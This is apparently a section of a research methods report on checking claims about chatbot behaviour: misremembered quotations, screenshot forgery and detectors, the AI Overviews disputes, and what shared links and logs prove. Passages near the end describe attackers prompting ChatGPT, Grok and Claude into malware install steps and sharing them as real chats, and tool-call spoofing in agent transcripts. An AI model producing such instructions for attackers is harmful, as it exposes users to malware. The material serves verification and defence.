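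The million-dollar line, by contrast, came from remarks Nixon made repeatedly on March 21, which Dean condensed into one sentence and placed on the wrong day. Neisser used the term "repisodic" for memories that feel like a single episode but represent a repeated one. Someone who has argued with a chatbot for weeks could likewise produce a quotation that fairly represents what it generally said but doesn't appear in any log.

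Questioning made Dean's testimony less accurate. When Senator Howard Baker kept pressing for Nixon's exact language, Dean at first avoided the question, then agreed that an invented compliment was "close to the exact language". He also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter had been "contained", a word that isn't in the transcript. A researcher who asks someone who posted about a model for its exact words may likewise get wording that the person came up with only when asked.

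Dean was one ambitious man under great pressure, and Neisser guessed that most people reconstruct less. The transcripts are also imperfect. According to History News Network, accurately transcribing one hour of tape takes about 100 hours. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin quote a trial exhibit's version of Nixon's remark about getting a million dollars, which has an "And" and a repeated "I" that the White House transcript lacks. Differences that small don't affect the comparison with Dean.

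### Journalists' quotations

Many journalists work under strict rules for quoting people. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word*, the paper's editor said that what is inside quotation marks "should be what the person said".

The linguist Adrienne Lehrer checked printed quotations against tape recordings. The *Deseret News* reported that 40% of the quotations in national publications' coverage of the 1984 presidential debates were not verbatim. Among Arizona newspaper reporters and writers for University of Arizona publications, only 10% were verbatim. The national reporters may have done better because anyone could check a televised debate. Lehrer thought the errors were unintentional and mostly trivial, such as "landscaping" for "greenery". But one writer changed "Spanish" to "Mexican", and another turned a candidate's question, "Isn't the real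 question, will we be better off?", into a statement. Changes like these would matter in a report of what a chatbot said, because "Should I delete the file?" and "I should delete the file" describe different behaviour.

Tillinghast, in *Newspaper Errors*, notes that people cited in news articles find at least one mistake, often a misquotation, in about half of those articles. Reporters dispute most of these claims, and the disputes are hard to settle when no recording exists.

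American courts have had to decide how much inaccuracy libel law allows in quotations. Jeffrey Masson, a former psychoanalyst, sued the *New Yorker* writer Janet Malcolm over quotations in a profile. Indiana University's *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?* reports that Malcolm's lawyer admitted only to changing "a word here and a word there". The evidence for checking the quotations was unusually good, because Malcolm had notes and, according to Language Log's *More unquotations from the New Yorker*, about 40 hours of taped interviews.

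Lower courts sided with Malcolm, but the US Supreme Court revived the case in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). It held that a writer who deliberately alters a quotation has knowingly published a falsehood only if the alteration materially changes the meaning. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he changed his name because "it sounded better", whereas on tape he said he "just liked" it, and the Court considered that difference immaterial. Malcolm also quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo". The nearest taped remark was that colleagues saw him as "a private asset but a public liability", and the Court ruled that a jury could find this difference material.

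A researcher can use this test for claims about what a model advised or admitted, where dropping a "may" would be a material change. The test is too loose for a study of the model's style, where "sorry" and "I apologise" might count as different results. It also requires the model's original words, which readers of a post seldom have.

### Memory of conversations with chatbots

Besides forgetting how something was worded, a person talking to a chatbot may forget who contributed what. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this with 184 people in *The AI Memory Gap*. Participants thought up short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot, whose text they had to paste in. About a week later they saw their sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones, and said whether the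 idea and the wording had come from them alone or with AI support. The table gives the accuracy estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

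Participants did worst when they had put a chatbot's idea into their own words. They were right about whose idea it was 37.7% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Their average confidence was still 80 out of 100. The screen showed only the sentence they had written, which probably misled them.

A second analysis estimated that when people had forgotten the source, they guessed "AI" for 60% of sentences but only 43% of ideas. If complaints follow the same pattern, users might attribute their own wording to a model, and might also forget that a plan came from the model. "It told me to cancel the insurance" could describe a suggestion that the user made and the model accepted.

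In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 volunteers write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, then asked them to quote from what they had written. According to Slashdot's summary, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not quote any line of their essay in the first session, and none quoted one correctly. In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that each group had only 18 people and that Kosmyna and colleagues don't explain how they matched quotations to essays. The ChatGPT essays may also have had more complex sentences, which are harder to quote. The result is a reason to doubt users' recall of text they accepted from a model, but 83% is not a reliable estimate of how often recall fails.

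The design of the chat window may also affect how accurately people repeat what a chatbot said. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One showed its reply only while the user held down four keys, and another hid its reply after 15 seconds. All six increased people's sense of owning the text compared with an ordinary chatbot, but only some affected recall or recognition, so extra effort alone evidently doesn't make people remember the words.

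It is also unclear whether people remember less from talking to a chatbot than to a person. *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (2026) found no overall difference in how much patients recalled from consultations with a human and with a supposed AI. In *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning* (2026), people remembered a route better if they believed they had learned it with a human, and the difference remained a week later. Neither result concerns memory for exact wording.

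None of these experiments asked users to quote a chatbot's reply from memory and then checked the quotations against the log. In a simple direct test, researchers could give people a frustrating task with a chatbot, ask them a week later to write a complaint, and let only half of them reopen the chat. Comparing the complaints with the logs would show how often users change the wording or meaning, or attribute words to the wrong speaker. Vanderbilt University (2025) has announced a three-year project with more than 100 new participants, which should at least improve understanding of what people remember of conversations in general.

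### A working rule for remembered quotations

Until someone runs that test, we can reasonably assume that a remembered quotation is better evidence of a reply's topic and stance than of its wording, unless the quotation is short, striking or copied at the time. The evidence supports this assumption but not all of the exceptions.

Dean got most of the topics and Nixon's stance right, but he got his own stance wrong, remembering a cheerful prediction as a warning. So the rule is more reliable for what the other party said than for what the reporter said. If a user misremembers their prompt, output that the prompt elicited can look spontaneous.

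People repeat short quotations more accurately than long ones only for a moment after hearing them. Lehrer's explanation for the newspaper errors was that people can remember about one clause word for word before the next one displaces it. Dean was wrong about even the single word "contained" when he reported it months later.

People are more likely to remember striking remarks, but not word for word. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report that people remember jokes and out-of-place comments better than routine ones, and that they recognise sexually explicit remarks better even after five weeks. They add that people remember exact wording poorly even when the content is explicit or illicit. Dean forgot Nixon's vivid compliment about "putting your fingers in the leaks", although he wanted praise most of all. He remembered the word "cancer", which he had chosen beforehand and used repeatedly. Repetition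 seems to preserve wording better than vividness does, but a user who retells a story may be repeating a version that was wrong from the start.

The remaining option is to copy what was said, or at least to write something down early. Vanderbilt University (2023) describes a study in which one person in each pair wrote a memo soon after a conversation. Such memos can be fuller and more accurate than what either person recalls later. After a week, only 4.7% of the conversation's details appeared in both partners' recollections, so two honest witnesses may recall few of the same details.

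When researchers compared investigators' supposedly verbatim notes of interviews with children against audio recordings, the notes contained almost no invented details but lacked 25% of the relevant ones. The investigators had also left out 57% of their own utterances, which hid how often a child was answering a specific prompt. Chatbot users who save a surprising answer can easily leave out their own prompts too.

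The rule would be better without its exceptions for short and striking quotations. Coders can treat a remembered quotation as a paraphrase in the analysis while still recording that the user put it in quotation marks. In the invented post about the deleted file, "I panicked" would then support the claim that the model described its behaviour in emotional terms, but coders should leave it out of a count of models that used the word "panicked".

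### Telling copied text from remembered text

As with Tannen's work on constructed dialogue, the error rates for conversation and journalism don't carry over directly to forum posts about chatbots, because users can scroll back and copy a reply instead of remembering it. But users don't always copy. They may post from another device, delete the chat, or tell the story to someone else. One man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT told his doctors about the conversation, but they never saw it.

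Several features of a quotation suggest that the user pasted it:

- **Leftover formatting.** Chatbots often mark bold text and headings with asterisks and number signs, which can survive pasting. So can button labels such as "Copy code".
- **A change of style.** If a user writes without capitals or apostrophes, a quotation with perfect punctuation probably came from somewhere else.
- **Useless detail.** A long file path, a stock warning or a closing offer of further help adds nothing to a complaint, and few people would remember it.
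- **Length.** Few people can reproduce three full sentences from memory, with every qualification in place.

Quotations recalled from memory tend to be short and to sound like the person quoting. Their wording also changes between retellings, so a user who quotes the model one way in a post and another way in the comments is probably quoting from memory.

These signs are inferred from how copying works, and any of them can be misleading. Some forums strip out formatting, and a user may tidy a pasted quotation. If someone asks a chatbot to write the complaint, the whole post will look like model output, including any invented quotations. Style is the least reliable of the four signs. In the memory experiment, 58% of participants said that features such as tone and grammar could help them judge who had written a text, but Zindulka and colleagues cite research in which people identified AI-generated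 text at close to chance.

A researcher can measure how well the signs work on a particular forum by using posts that include both a quotation and a link to the full conversation. Coders can sort the quotations into "copied", "remembered" and "unclear" without opening the links, and then compare each one with the conversation. If a tenth of the quotations they called copied differ from the original, a tenth is a rough estimate of the error rate for similar posts without a link. The true rate may be higher, since users who publish the whole conversation have more reason to quote it correctly.

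## Tracing a screenshot and checking whether it is authentic

A screenshot doesn't rely on the user's memory of the reply. But anyone can fake one, and a genuine one can lose its caption, date and source as people repost it. The researcher should preserve the post before examining the image.

### Preserving the post and finding its source

Human rights investigators have the same problem with videos and photographs from war zones. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school, explains how to collect such material so that a court could rely on it. Few chatbot studies need to meet that standard, but most of the steps are quick.

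Investigators should decide whether to collect an item before they save it. OHCHR tells them to avoid collecting more than they need and to check that collecting the item would not violate anyone's privacy. A complaint about a chatbot can include a diagnosis, a child's name or a page of somebody else's contract. A researcher studying how models word their refusals can save the image and caption without saving the user's other posts.

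For a post worth keeping, the researcher should:

1. Record the full web address and the time, including the time zone, from an accurate clock.
2. Save the page's source code and a capture of the whole page, with the caption and any comments that explain the image.
3. Download the image file itself, at the largest size the site offers, instead of taking a screenshot of the screenshot.
4. Compute a hash of each file.
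5. Store the originals untouched and work on copies.

The protocol's minimum for evidence in court is the address, the source code and the full-page capture. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the string has 64 characters, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. If the hash still matches a year later, the file has not changed since the researcher collected it, though someone may have altered the image before then.

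A public web archive adds a dated copy that the researcher doesn't control, which helps if anyone accuses the researcher of tampering. But it may keep the post public after the user has deleted it, so a private copy is better for posts about health or family.

The next task is to find the earliest posting. Reverse image search looks for web pages with the same or a similar picture, and searching for a distinctive sentence from the reply can find copies it misses. Earlier copies are often sharper and may show more of the screen. OHCHR recommends describing the result as the "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an older one or shared the image privately before it became public.

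Researchers who run a reverse image search should open the matching pages themselves and ignore any AI summary. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches for stills from misleading videos that the fact-checking charity had already investigated. Google's AI summaries failed on at least ten of the clips.

The first poster's other posts can also help. The screenshot is less credible if they regularly publish invented chats as jokes, and more credible if they asked for help with the same task an hour earlier.

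The researcher can then ask the poster privately for the original image file and the full conversation. A shared link or an exported chat would be a stronger record than any image. As John Dean's testimony showed, asking for records is better than asking for recollections. The poster may refuse because the rest of the chat is private, so a refusal isn't evidence of forgery. For the lease post, the most useful message to request is the one just above "Yes. I lied to you."

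### How a false screenshot can arise

Image editing is only one source of misleading screenshots, and some of the others leave no trace in the image.

| Origin | What the image contains | What analysis of the pixels may find |
|---|---|---|
| Page text altered before capture | A real screen displaying false words | Usually nothing |
| Mock-chat template | Invented messages in an imitation of the chat window | Usually nothing, though the design may be wrong |
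| Image edited after capture | A real screen with some words replaced | A mismatch around the edit |
| Image generator | A picture of a screen that never existed | Traces of the generator |
| Cropping | Part of a real conversation | Nothing that reveals the missing text |

Pixel forensics means checking an image for inconsistencies. A camera or screen-capture program leaves fairly uniform patterns of noise, sharpness and compression across an image. When someone pastes a new word over an old one, the patch may have slightly different patterns, or its edges may not blend with the background.

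Someone can fake a reply by changing the web page before taking the screenshot. A browser displays a local copy of the page, and the user can change the words in that copy without affecting the company's records. The browser draws the false words with the same font, colours and smoothing as the real ones, and the capture program records everything at once, so the image itself is unedited even though the reply is fake.

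A cropped screenshot can mislead even when every word in it is verbatim model output. If a user asks a model to write a villain's speech and posts only the speech, pixel analysis will correctly find no tampering.

### Checking the image

The researcher can start by checking the interface, which needs no special software. Buttons, icons and menus should match the product as it looked on the claimed date, which the researcher can check against release notes and other people's screenshots from that week. For example, a ChatGPT screenshot that shows the old version counter but is dated after its removal would need an explanation. The mismatch may be innocent, since companies often give a new design to some users before others, and the phone app can look different from the website.

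The wrong font, uneven line spacing or text that runs past the edge of its bubble can be signs that a screenshot was made from a template or edited. However, a phone set to large text can also produce strange line breaks, so the researcher should compare the image with a real chat at several text sizes.

If the model label in a screenshot names a model that the company had not released by the screenshot's stated date, either the date or the image is wrong. A correct label is only weak evidence that the screenshot is authentic, because a forger can copy one from any real screenshot.

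A researcher can also check whether the times are in a possible order. After allowing for time zones, any timestamp in the chat should be no later than the time on the phone's clock, and neither should be later than the first post that contains the screenshot.

Metadata, the information a file stores about itself, may record when a device created an image and which software last saved it. This information is usually lost when someone posts the image. OHCHR notes that platforms often convert uploaded files, so the metadata describes the new file instead of the original. This is one reason to ask the poster for the original file. Even in the original, someone may have edited the metadata, and the creation date may only show when someone copied the file.

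Content Credentials are a more secure kind of metadata, based on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Software that creates or edits an image attaches a cryptographically signed record of what it did. If someone later changes the image without adding to the record, the signature check fails.

A supposed chat screenshot with a valid credential from an image generator is probably a fake, although someone may have used the generator only to sharpen a real screenshot. Most screenshots have no credential. Many sites remove credentials when users upload a file, and taking a screenshot of an image creates a new file without the original's credential, so a missing credential is not evidence of either forgery or authenticity. A valid credential on a photograph of a laptop can establish that a particular camera took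 the picture, but the words on the laptop's screen could still be false.

A researcher can't prove that a screenshot is authentic from the image alone, though one impossible detail can prove that it is fake. A careful forger gets the details right, and someone who alters a real page gets most of them right without trying. The researcher therefore needs evidence from outside the image, such as the company's log or a copy of the conversation on the company's site.

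Coders can record the result as "contradicted", "no contradiction found" or "confirmed independently". The lease screenshot would almost automatically be coded "no contradiction found", because its crop left so little to check. Coders should also note how many checks they could make, since an uncropped screenshot that passes six checks deserves more trust than a single line of text that can't be checked at all.

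### What forgery detectors can and cannot catch

Detectors are programs trained to distinguish real images from edited or generated ones. Many were trained mainly on photographs and can do much worse on pictures of text.

*A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent detectors that had scored between 91% and 98% on older collections. The new test mixed images from two current generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, with an equal number of real images, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored between 57% and 83% on the GPT Image2 set, although the paper's results by image type imply about 69%, not 57%, for the lowest scorer. Two of the four caught fewer than half of the GPT Image2 fakes among documents, tables, web pages and screenshots. One detector labelled 81% of the real natural images as fake.

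Zhang and colleagues shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels and added compression and slight blur to imitate online sharing. That would make the small text in most screenshots hard to read, so detectors might do better on an original file.

For *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT Image 2 to make 600 fake images that look like evidence, such as notices, receipts, news pages and chat windows, and collected 450 real images for comparison. The table gives results for some of the systems they tested. "Interfaces" covers chat windows, web pages and social media pages.

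| System | All fakes caught | Fake interfaces caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 AI models that accept images | 31.2% | 23.3% | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the most useful of the 15 | 69.5% | 46.0% | 4.0% |
| Hive AI, the best commercial detector | 75.2% | 67.0% | 0.9% |

When Yang and colleagues limited false alarms to 5% of real images, the 15 models caught 10.5% of the fakes on average, and the three commercial detectors caught 57.6%. They also asked 20 university students to judge a mixed set of 200 images, with five students per image. By majority vote, the students caught 63% of the fakes but also flagged 27% of the real images.

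The AI models often took a tidy layout as a sign of authenticity. When they accepted a fake and explained why, they mentioned interface or screenshot conventions 61% of the time. The share of fakes that the proprietary models caught was about 10 percentage points lower when the image looked cropped than when it looked like a clean screenshot. Newer models may do better, but cropping will still remove information.

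*So-Fake* (2025) describes the same mistake with an altered screenshot of a post by Mark Zuckerberg. One part of a detection system classified the image as real because it had a typical layout and no inconsistent fonts or visible seams. A second part detected a small anomaly, and the system correctly classified the image as altered.

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 screenshots, of which 100 are fakes from an image generator. At the students' rates, a panel would flag 63 fakes and 243 real images, so only about a fifth of the flagged images would be fake. At Hive AI's rates for fake interfaces and real images, the detector would flag 67 fakes and about eight real images, so roughly nine in ten flagged images would be fake, but it would miss 33 fakes. Its low false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four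 mistakes in 450 real images.

Few tests cover chat windows. *TextShield-R1* (2026) presents almost 46,000 fake images, drawn from documents, identity-style cards and text in everyday scenes. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) includes generated screens from apps such as WeChat and Telegram, but its test set has only 71 images in total. All the fakes in both benchmarks came from image generators, so the results don't apply to screenshots of pages whose text was altered before capture.

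A detector's warning is a good reason to ask for the original file, but Yang and colleagues advise against accusing someone of fabrication on that basis alone. The other checks are still necessary when the detector finds nothing.

### Real and faked AI Overviews in May 2024

In May 2024, Google started showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results for users in the United States. Within about a week, people were sharing screenshots of absurd or dangerous answers, some real and some faked.

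Reporters confirmed some of the errors by searching for themselves. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reported that its writer had seen the feature recommend eating one to three rocks a day, advice that came from the satirical site The Onion. An Associated Press report in Newsday described a reporter asking Google whether cats had been on the moon and getting the answer that astronauts had met and played with them.

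On May 30 Google acknowledged that some odd and inaccurate overviews were real, and discussed the ones about rocks and using glue on pizza. It also said that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". It denied that any overview had ever given dangerous advice about depression, smoking while pregnant or leaving dogs in cars.

Google had good evidence for this, since it could presumably check its own records. But outsiders couldn't inspect those records, and Google had an obvious interest in making the problem look smaller. Its admission about the rocks is therefore more persuasive on its own than its denial about depression. Platformer, which was otherwise highly critical of Google, gave the denial some support by also reporting that many of the most viral screenshots were fake.

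Google encouraged readers to check suspicious screenshots by running the searches themselves. This could have worked on the day a screenshot appeared, but it was poor advice by May 30, because the statement that gave it also announced more than a dozen technical changes to reduce such errors. Platformer had already found that the rock recommendation was gone. The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) reported that only one of six queries Google had used to demonstrate the feature still produced an overview. By then, a search that didn't reproduce a screenshot could mean that the screenshot was fake, that Google had fixed the error, or that Google had turned the feature off for that query.

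News coverage made it harder to tell which examples were real. Quartz stated as fact that an overview had suggested that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Later in the same article, it quoted Google's denial that the overviews about depression had ever appeared, without reconciling the two. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* reported Google as saying that "most" of the shared screenshots were fake, but Google had said "a very large number", which could be well under half. A researcher relying on that paraphrase might wrongly conclude that a typical screenshot was probably fake.

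Google also said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This figure doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong, because the policies cover harmful or obscene material. A false claim about cats on the moon would probably not violate them.

A year later, another viral screenshot was easier to confirm. A Reddit user had asked Google whether it was 2025, and the AI overview answered that it was still 2024. Android Authority (2025) quoted Google as saying it was working on an update to address "this type of issue". Admitting the problem was against Google's interest, so the statement supports the screenshot. Google then said it had fixed the error, but TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that the fix worked only most of the time. A sceptic who tried the query once after the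 fix would probably have seen a correct answer and might have called a genuine screenshot fake.

### The dispute over "incomplete screenshots"

In January 2026 Google challenged the Guardian's examples of AI Overviews on different grounds. The Guardian had searched for health information and shown the resulting overviews to charities and medical experts. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* summarises their objections. Pancreatic Cancer UK said that advice to avoid high-fat foods was "completely incorrect" for patients and could leave them less fit for treatment. Another charity objected to an overview that listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer.

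Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, as far as it could tell, the overviews linked to well-known sources and recommended seeking expert advice. In the reply reported by Search Engine Journal, Google objected to the missing context but did not call the examples fake. In 2024, it had said that some reported overviews never existed.

This objection can be reasonable. EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* reports one criticism that overviews about normal ranges for liver tests failed to account for age, sex and ethnicity. A cropped screenshot would be misleading if it left out a part of such an overview that explained those differences. But a link and a suggestion to see a doctor wouldn't correct the advice about fat, because the patient might follow it before the appointment. For each example, the researcher has to ask what the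 missing text would need to contain to change the conclusion.

The Guardian had stronger evidence than an anonymous screenshot because its journalists ran the searches themselves. They also found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, so neither Google nor a reader could disprove an example by repeating the search and getting a different answer.

EMARKETER reports that Google later removed the overviews for a few of the health questions. The removals fit the Guardian's account but aren't an admission of error, since a company might remove a defensible answer to end bad publicity. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states that the overviews gave dangerous recommendations. Its summary is labeled as AI-generated, and the entry relies on the Guardian's investigation, so it isn't independent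 confirmation.

*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a later Guardian article published by the Irish Examiner, reports that Google did not deny that its disclaimers are absent when users first see medical advice, or that they appear below it in smaller, lighter type. An accurate screenshot of the first view would therefore lack the disclaimer. That image would be the right evidence of what a user initially saw, but a study of everything the model generated would need the expanded version. Investigators can avoid disputes over whether a screenshot is complete by saving both views, along with the links, the exact query and the time.

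### Reading the text in an image

A researcher with thousands of screenshots needs software to turn them into searchable text, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, used OCR to study conversations with Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner. They downloaded 40,243 images from a Reddit forum for Replika users, extracted the text with Pytesseract, and used a custom dictionary to filter out irrelevant words, such as users' levels in the app and the names of phone networks. After dropping 4,853 images with no useful text, they had 35,390 excerpts.

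This kind of cleaning makes sense for studying conversations, but it can remove clues to authenticity, such as clock times and model labels. The researcher should therefore check the images first or keep the raw OCR output alongside the cleaned text.

OCR software may confuse a lowercase "l" with the number 1, skip an emoji or miss pale text on a coloured background. Most of these errors are harmless, but if the software drops the end of "can't", a refusal reads as an offer. A language model that reads images may handle unusual layouts better, but it can also fill in the rest of a sentence that was cropped. One precaution is to use both and have a person check the image wherever the results differ in a negation, a number or a name.

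The software also has to work out who wrote each message. In the Replika study, the researchers used horizontal position, attributing text on the left to the chatbot and text on the right to the user. That is sensible for an app with two columns of bubbles, but it can fail in several situations:

- Some chatbots spread their replies across the full width of the window, so the centre of a reply is not clearly on either side.
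- Apps in Arabic or Hebrew may reverse the layout.
- A crop can shift a bubble towards the opposite edge.
- A user may post a screenshot of a chat with a friend in which they discuss the bot, so neither speaker is the model.
- Error messages and safety notices may come from the app instead of the model, even when they appear on the model's side.

Colour, bubble shape and speaker names can resolve many of these cases, and the researcher should write separate rules for each app.

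To estimate how often the rules fail, a person can compare a random sample of the results with the original images. Suppose the checker finds the wrong speaker in 12 of 300 excerpts, an error rate of 4%. For a random sample of this size, an approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample (0.04) and *n* is the number of excerpts checked (300). The margin is about 0.022, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 6%. The researcher should report errors in wording separately from errors in identifying the speaker, because they affect different conclusions.

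Even a 4% error rate can badly distort the count of a rare behaviour. In 10,000 excerpts, for example, users might insult the chatbot 1,000 times and the chatbot might insult users 50 times. If the software swaps the speakers in 4% of each group, it will attribute 40 of the users' insults to the chatbot and two of the chatbot's insults to users. The study will then report 88 insults by the chatbot instead of 50, and nearly half of those 88 will be users' words. The researcher should therefore draw a second sample from the excerpts flagged as chatbot insults, or check all of them if there are only 88.

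Publishing a quoted line can compromise a user's privacy, because a reader may be able to find the original post by searching for it. The researchers in the Replika study altered or removed identifying details and avoided quoting sensitive conversations directly. This protects users, but later researchers shouldn't use an altered example as evidence of the chatbot's exact wording.

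## What shared links, exported chats and signed transcripts prove

A researcher who asks for more than a screenshot may get a link to the conversation on the company's site, or a file from the user's account or computer. These records often include both sides of the exchange, so they can show whether the model wrote "Yes. I lied to you" in reply to an open question or an order to confess. They differ in who could have changed them, and all of them can disappear.

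| Record | Who can alter it | What it may omit | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared link | The user, by choosing what to publish and updating it; the company | Custom instructions, system prompt, earlier or discarded turns | The user deletes the link, chat or account; the company removes the page |
| Account export | Anyone who holds the file | System prompt, chats the user had already deleted | The user deletes the file |
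| Local agent log | Anyone with access to the computer, sometimes including the agent | Instructions added on the company's servers | The user or the software deletes old sessions |
| API log | The developer who keeps it | Changes made by the provider or a service in between | The developer deletes it or never switched logging on |
| Provider's own record | The company | Events on the user's computer | The company deletes it at the user's request or on its own schedule |

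### What a shared link displays

OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link from a personal account shows the conversation as it was when the user created the link. Later messages appear only if the user selects "Update link", so two researchers who open the same link a week apart may read different text. Links from workplace and school accounts can include later messages automatically, but only members of the same workspace can open these links.

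A user can also limit a link to a single reply. The resulting page is genuine, but it can mislead just as a cropped screenshot can.

Even a link to the whole conversation doesn't show all of the model's input. OpenAI says that people who open a shared link don't see the user's custom instructions, so they wouldn't see an instruction to admit mistakes.

Conversation links are anonymous by default and stop working if the user deletes the conversation or the account, but a visitor who continues a shared chat gets a private copy that survives the deletion. Researchers can use this copy as a backup, in addition to saving and hashing the page on the day they collect it.

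Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini also offer public links to chats. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Claude.ai shared chats to spread ClickFix instructions and MacSync malware* reports that Claude's help pages describe shared chats as snapshots anyone with the link can view. A shared Claude chat can show the name of the account that shared it, but users choose that name themselves. Grok's shared conversations are on grok.com, where search engines can index them. OpenAI's rule on custom instructions may not apply to these three services, so a researcher should save the company's current help page along with the chat.

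### Whether anyone can fake a shared link

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected both screenshots and shared links, and wrote that the links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is partly right. A user can change the words in their own browser before taking a screenshot, but can't change what the company's server sends to everyone else who opens a shared link. However, criminals have used shared links to deceive people without changing what the server sends.

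On December 5, 2025, the security company Huntress investigated a Mac infected with AMOS, a program that steals passwords and files. According to its report *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the victim had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS" and opened a ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results. The conversation gave polite, numbered instructions, including a command that downloaded the malware. Huntress found the same instructions in a Grok conversation. Both pages were real conversations on the companies' own sites. Attackers had created and published the conversations and pushed them up the search rankings.

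Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a related campaign that used a fake installation guide for Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The attackers prompted ChatGPT until it produced the guide they wanted, then cleaned up the earlier dialogue before sharing the chat. A notice above the chat accurately identified the page as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and an anonymous user.

In May 2026 another security company, Moonlock, reproduced the trick on Claude. *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026) describes how Moonlock's staff opened an account under the name "Apple Support", had Claude repeat a set of malicious instructions word for word, and clicked "Share". Claude added a scam warning at the end, but the site still created a public page. The criminals' pages had no such warning. Moonlock thinks the criminals told Claude to remember the instructions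 and repeat them when given the prompt "Claude Code on Mac". Anyone who saw only that prompt and the reply would think Claude had come up with the instructions.

In these cases, the model generated the instructions because someone prompted it to. Jonathan Semon, an analyst at Huntress, suggested in IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* that attackers might also get a platform to fetch a file from another site and display its contents in the chat, so that outside text looks like the AI's reply. He presented this as plausible but did not report seeing anyone do it. If it works, a genuine link could display text that no model generated.

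A shared link proves that the company's site displayed this text as a conversation when the researcher opened it. It is also good evidence that a model generated the replies, since producing them another way would take more effort and most people who complain about a chatbot have no reason to bother. It does not prove that the model wrote the text unprompted, or that the page shows everything the model received. This matters for research on scheming, the subject of Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study, because a user who wants a sinister reply can ask for one and publish only the result.

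A familiar name on a genuine page can also mislead. Keverenge (2026) reports in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* that attackers used ChatGPT's Custom GPT feature, which lets users build and publish their own versions of the chatbot, to create one called "Plus 5.6". It appeared on the real ChatGPT site and sent visitors to a malicious page. A researcher who recorded "Plus 5.6" as the model would be recording a name the attackers made up.

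AI companies remove malicious shared chats. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* counted at least 45 malicious Claude links between May 6 and 14, 2026, and at least 61 between May 21 and June 14. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations after Trend Micro reported them. According to Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, such campaigns may last only hours or days before the provider takes the content down. A dead link could therefore mean that the company removed the page or that the user wanted privacy or had something to hide, and the researcher usually can't tell which.

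### Exports, logs and the provider's record

Many services let users download their chat history. An export can contain more than a shared link but is easier to alter, because the user can edit the file without leaving a trace. OpenAI's export lists the user's shared links, with an identification number for each link and for the conversation it came from, so a researcher with both records can match them and compare the text. If the text agrees, the link supports the wording of the export. The export also includes the user's custom instructions, which the link leaves out, but the user could have edited those without the comparison revealing it.

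An export may also contain years of unrelated private conversations, so the researcher should ask only for the relevant parts. A less intrusive check is a video call in which the user shares their screen, reloads the chat and scrolls through it. Reloading replaces any words the user has changed in the browser with the text from the company's server.

For agents that run commands or edit files, a log on the user's computer may be the best record. It can show that the agent ran a command to delete a folder, while the chat may show only what the agent said about it afterwards. But these logs are often ordinary text files that the user, or an agent with permission to change files, can edit.

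A log can be misleading even if nobody has edited it. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, two AI safety organisations, into an attack by AI agents on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The investigators reviewed roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and found successful "tool-call spoofing" in at least 96. A researcher who took every recorded tool call at face value would have misread those transcripts. The safest approach is to check the log against the effects of the actions it records, for example by checking whether a folder recorded as deleted is gone and when it disappeared.

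Developers who use a model through an API can log each request and reply, including the system prompt they wrote, the temperature setting and the model they asked for, so these logs are the best outside record for reconstructing the model's input. The logs don't show what happened after a request left the developer's software. Some developers buy access through an intermediary, which could change the request or pass it to a cheaper model.

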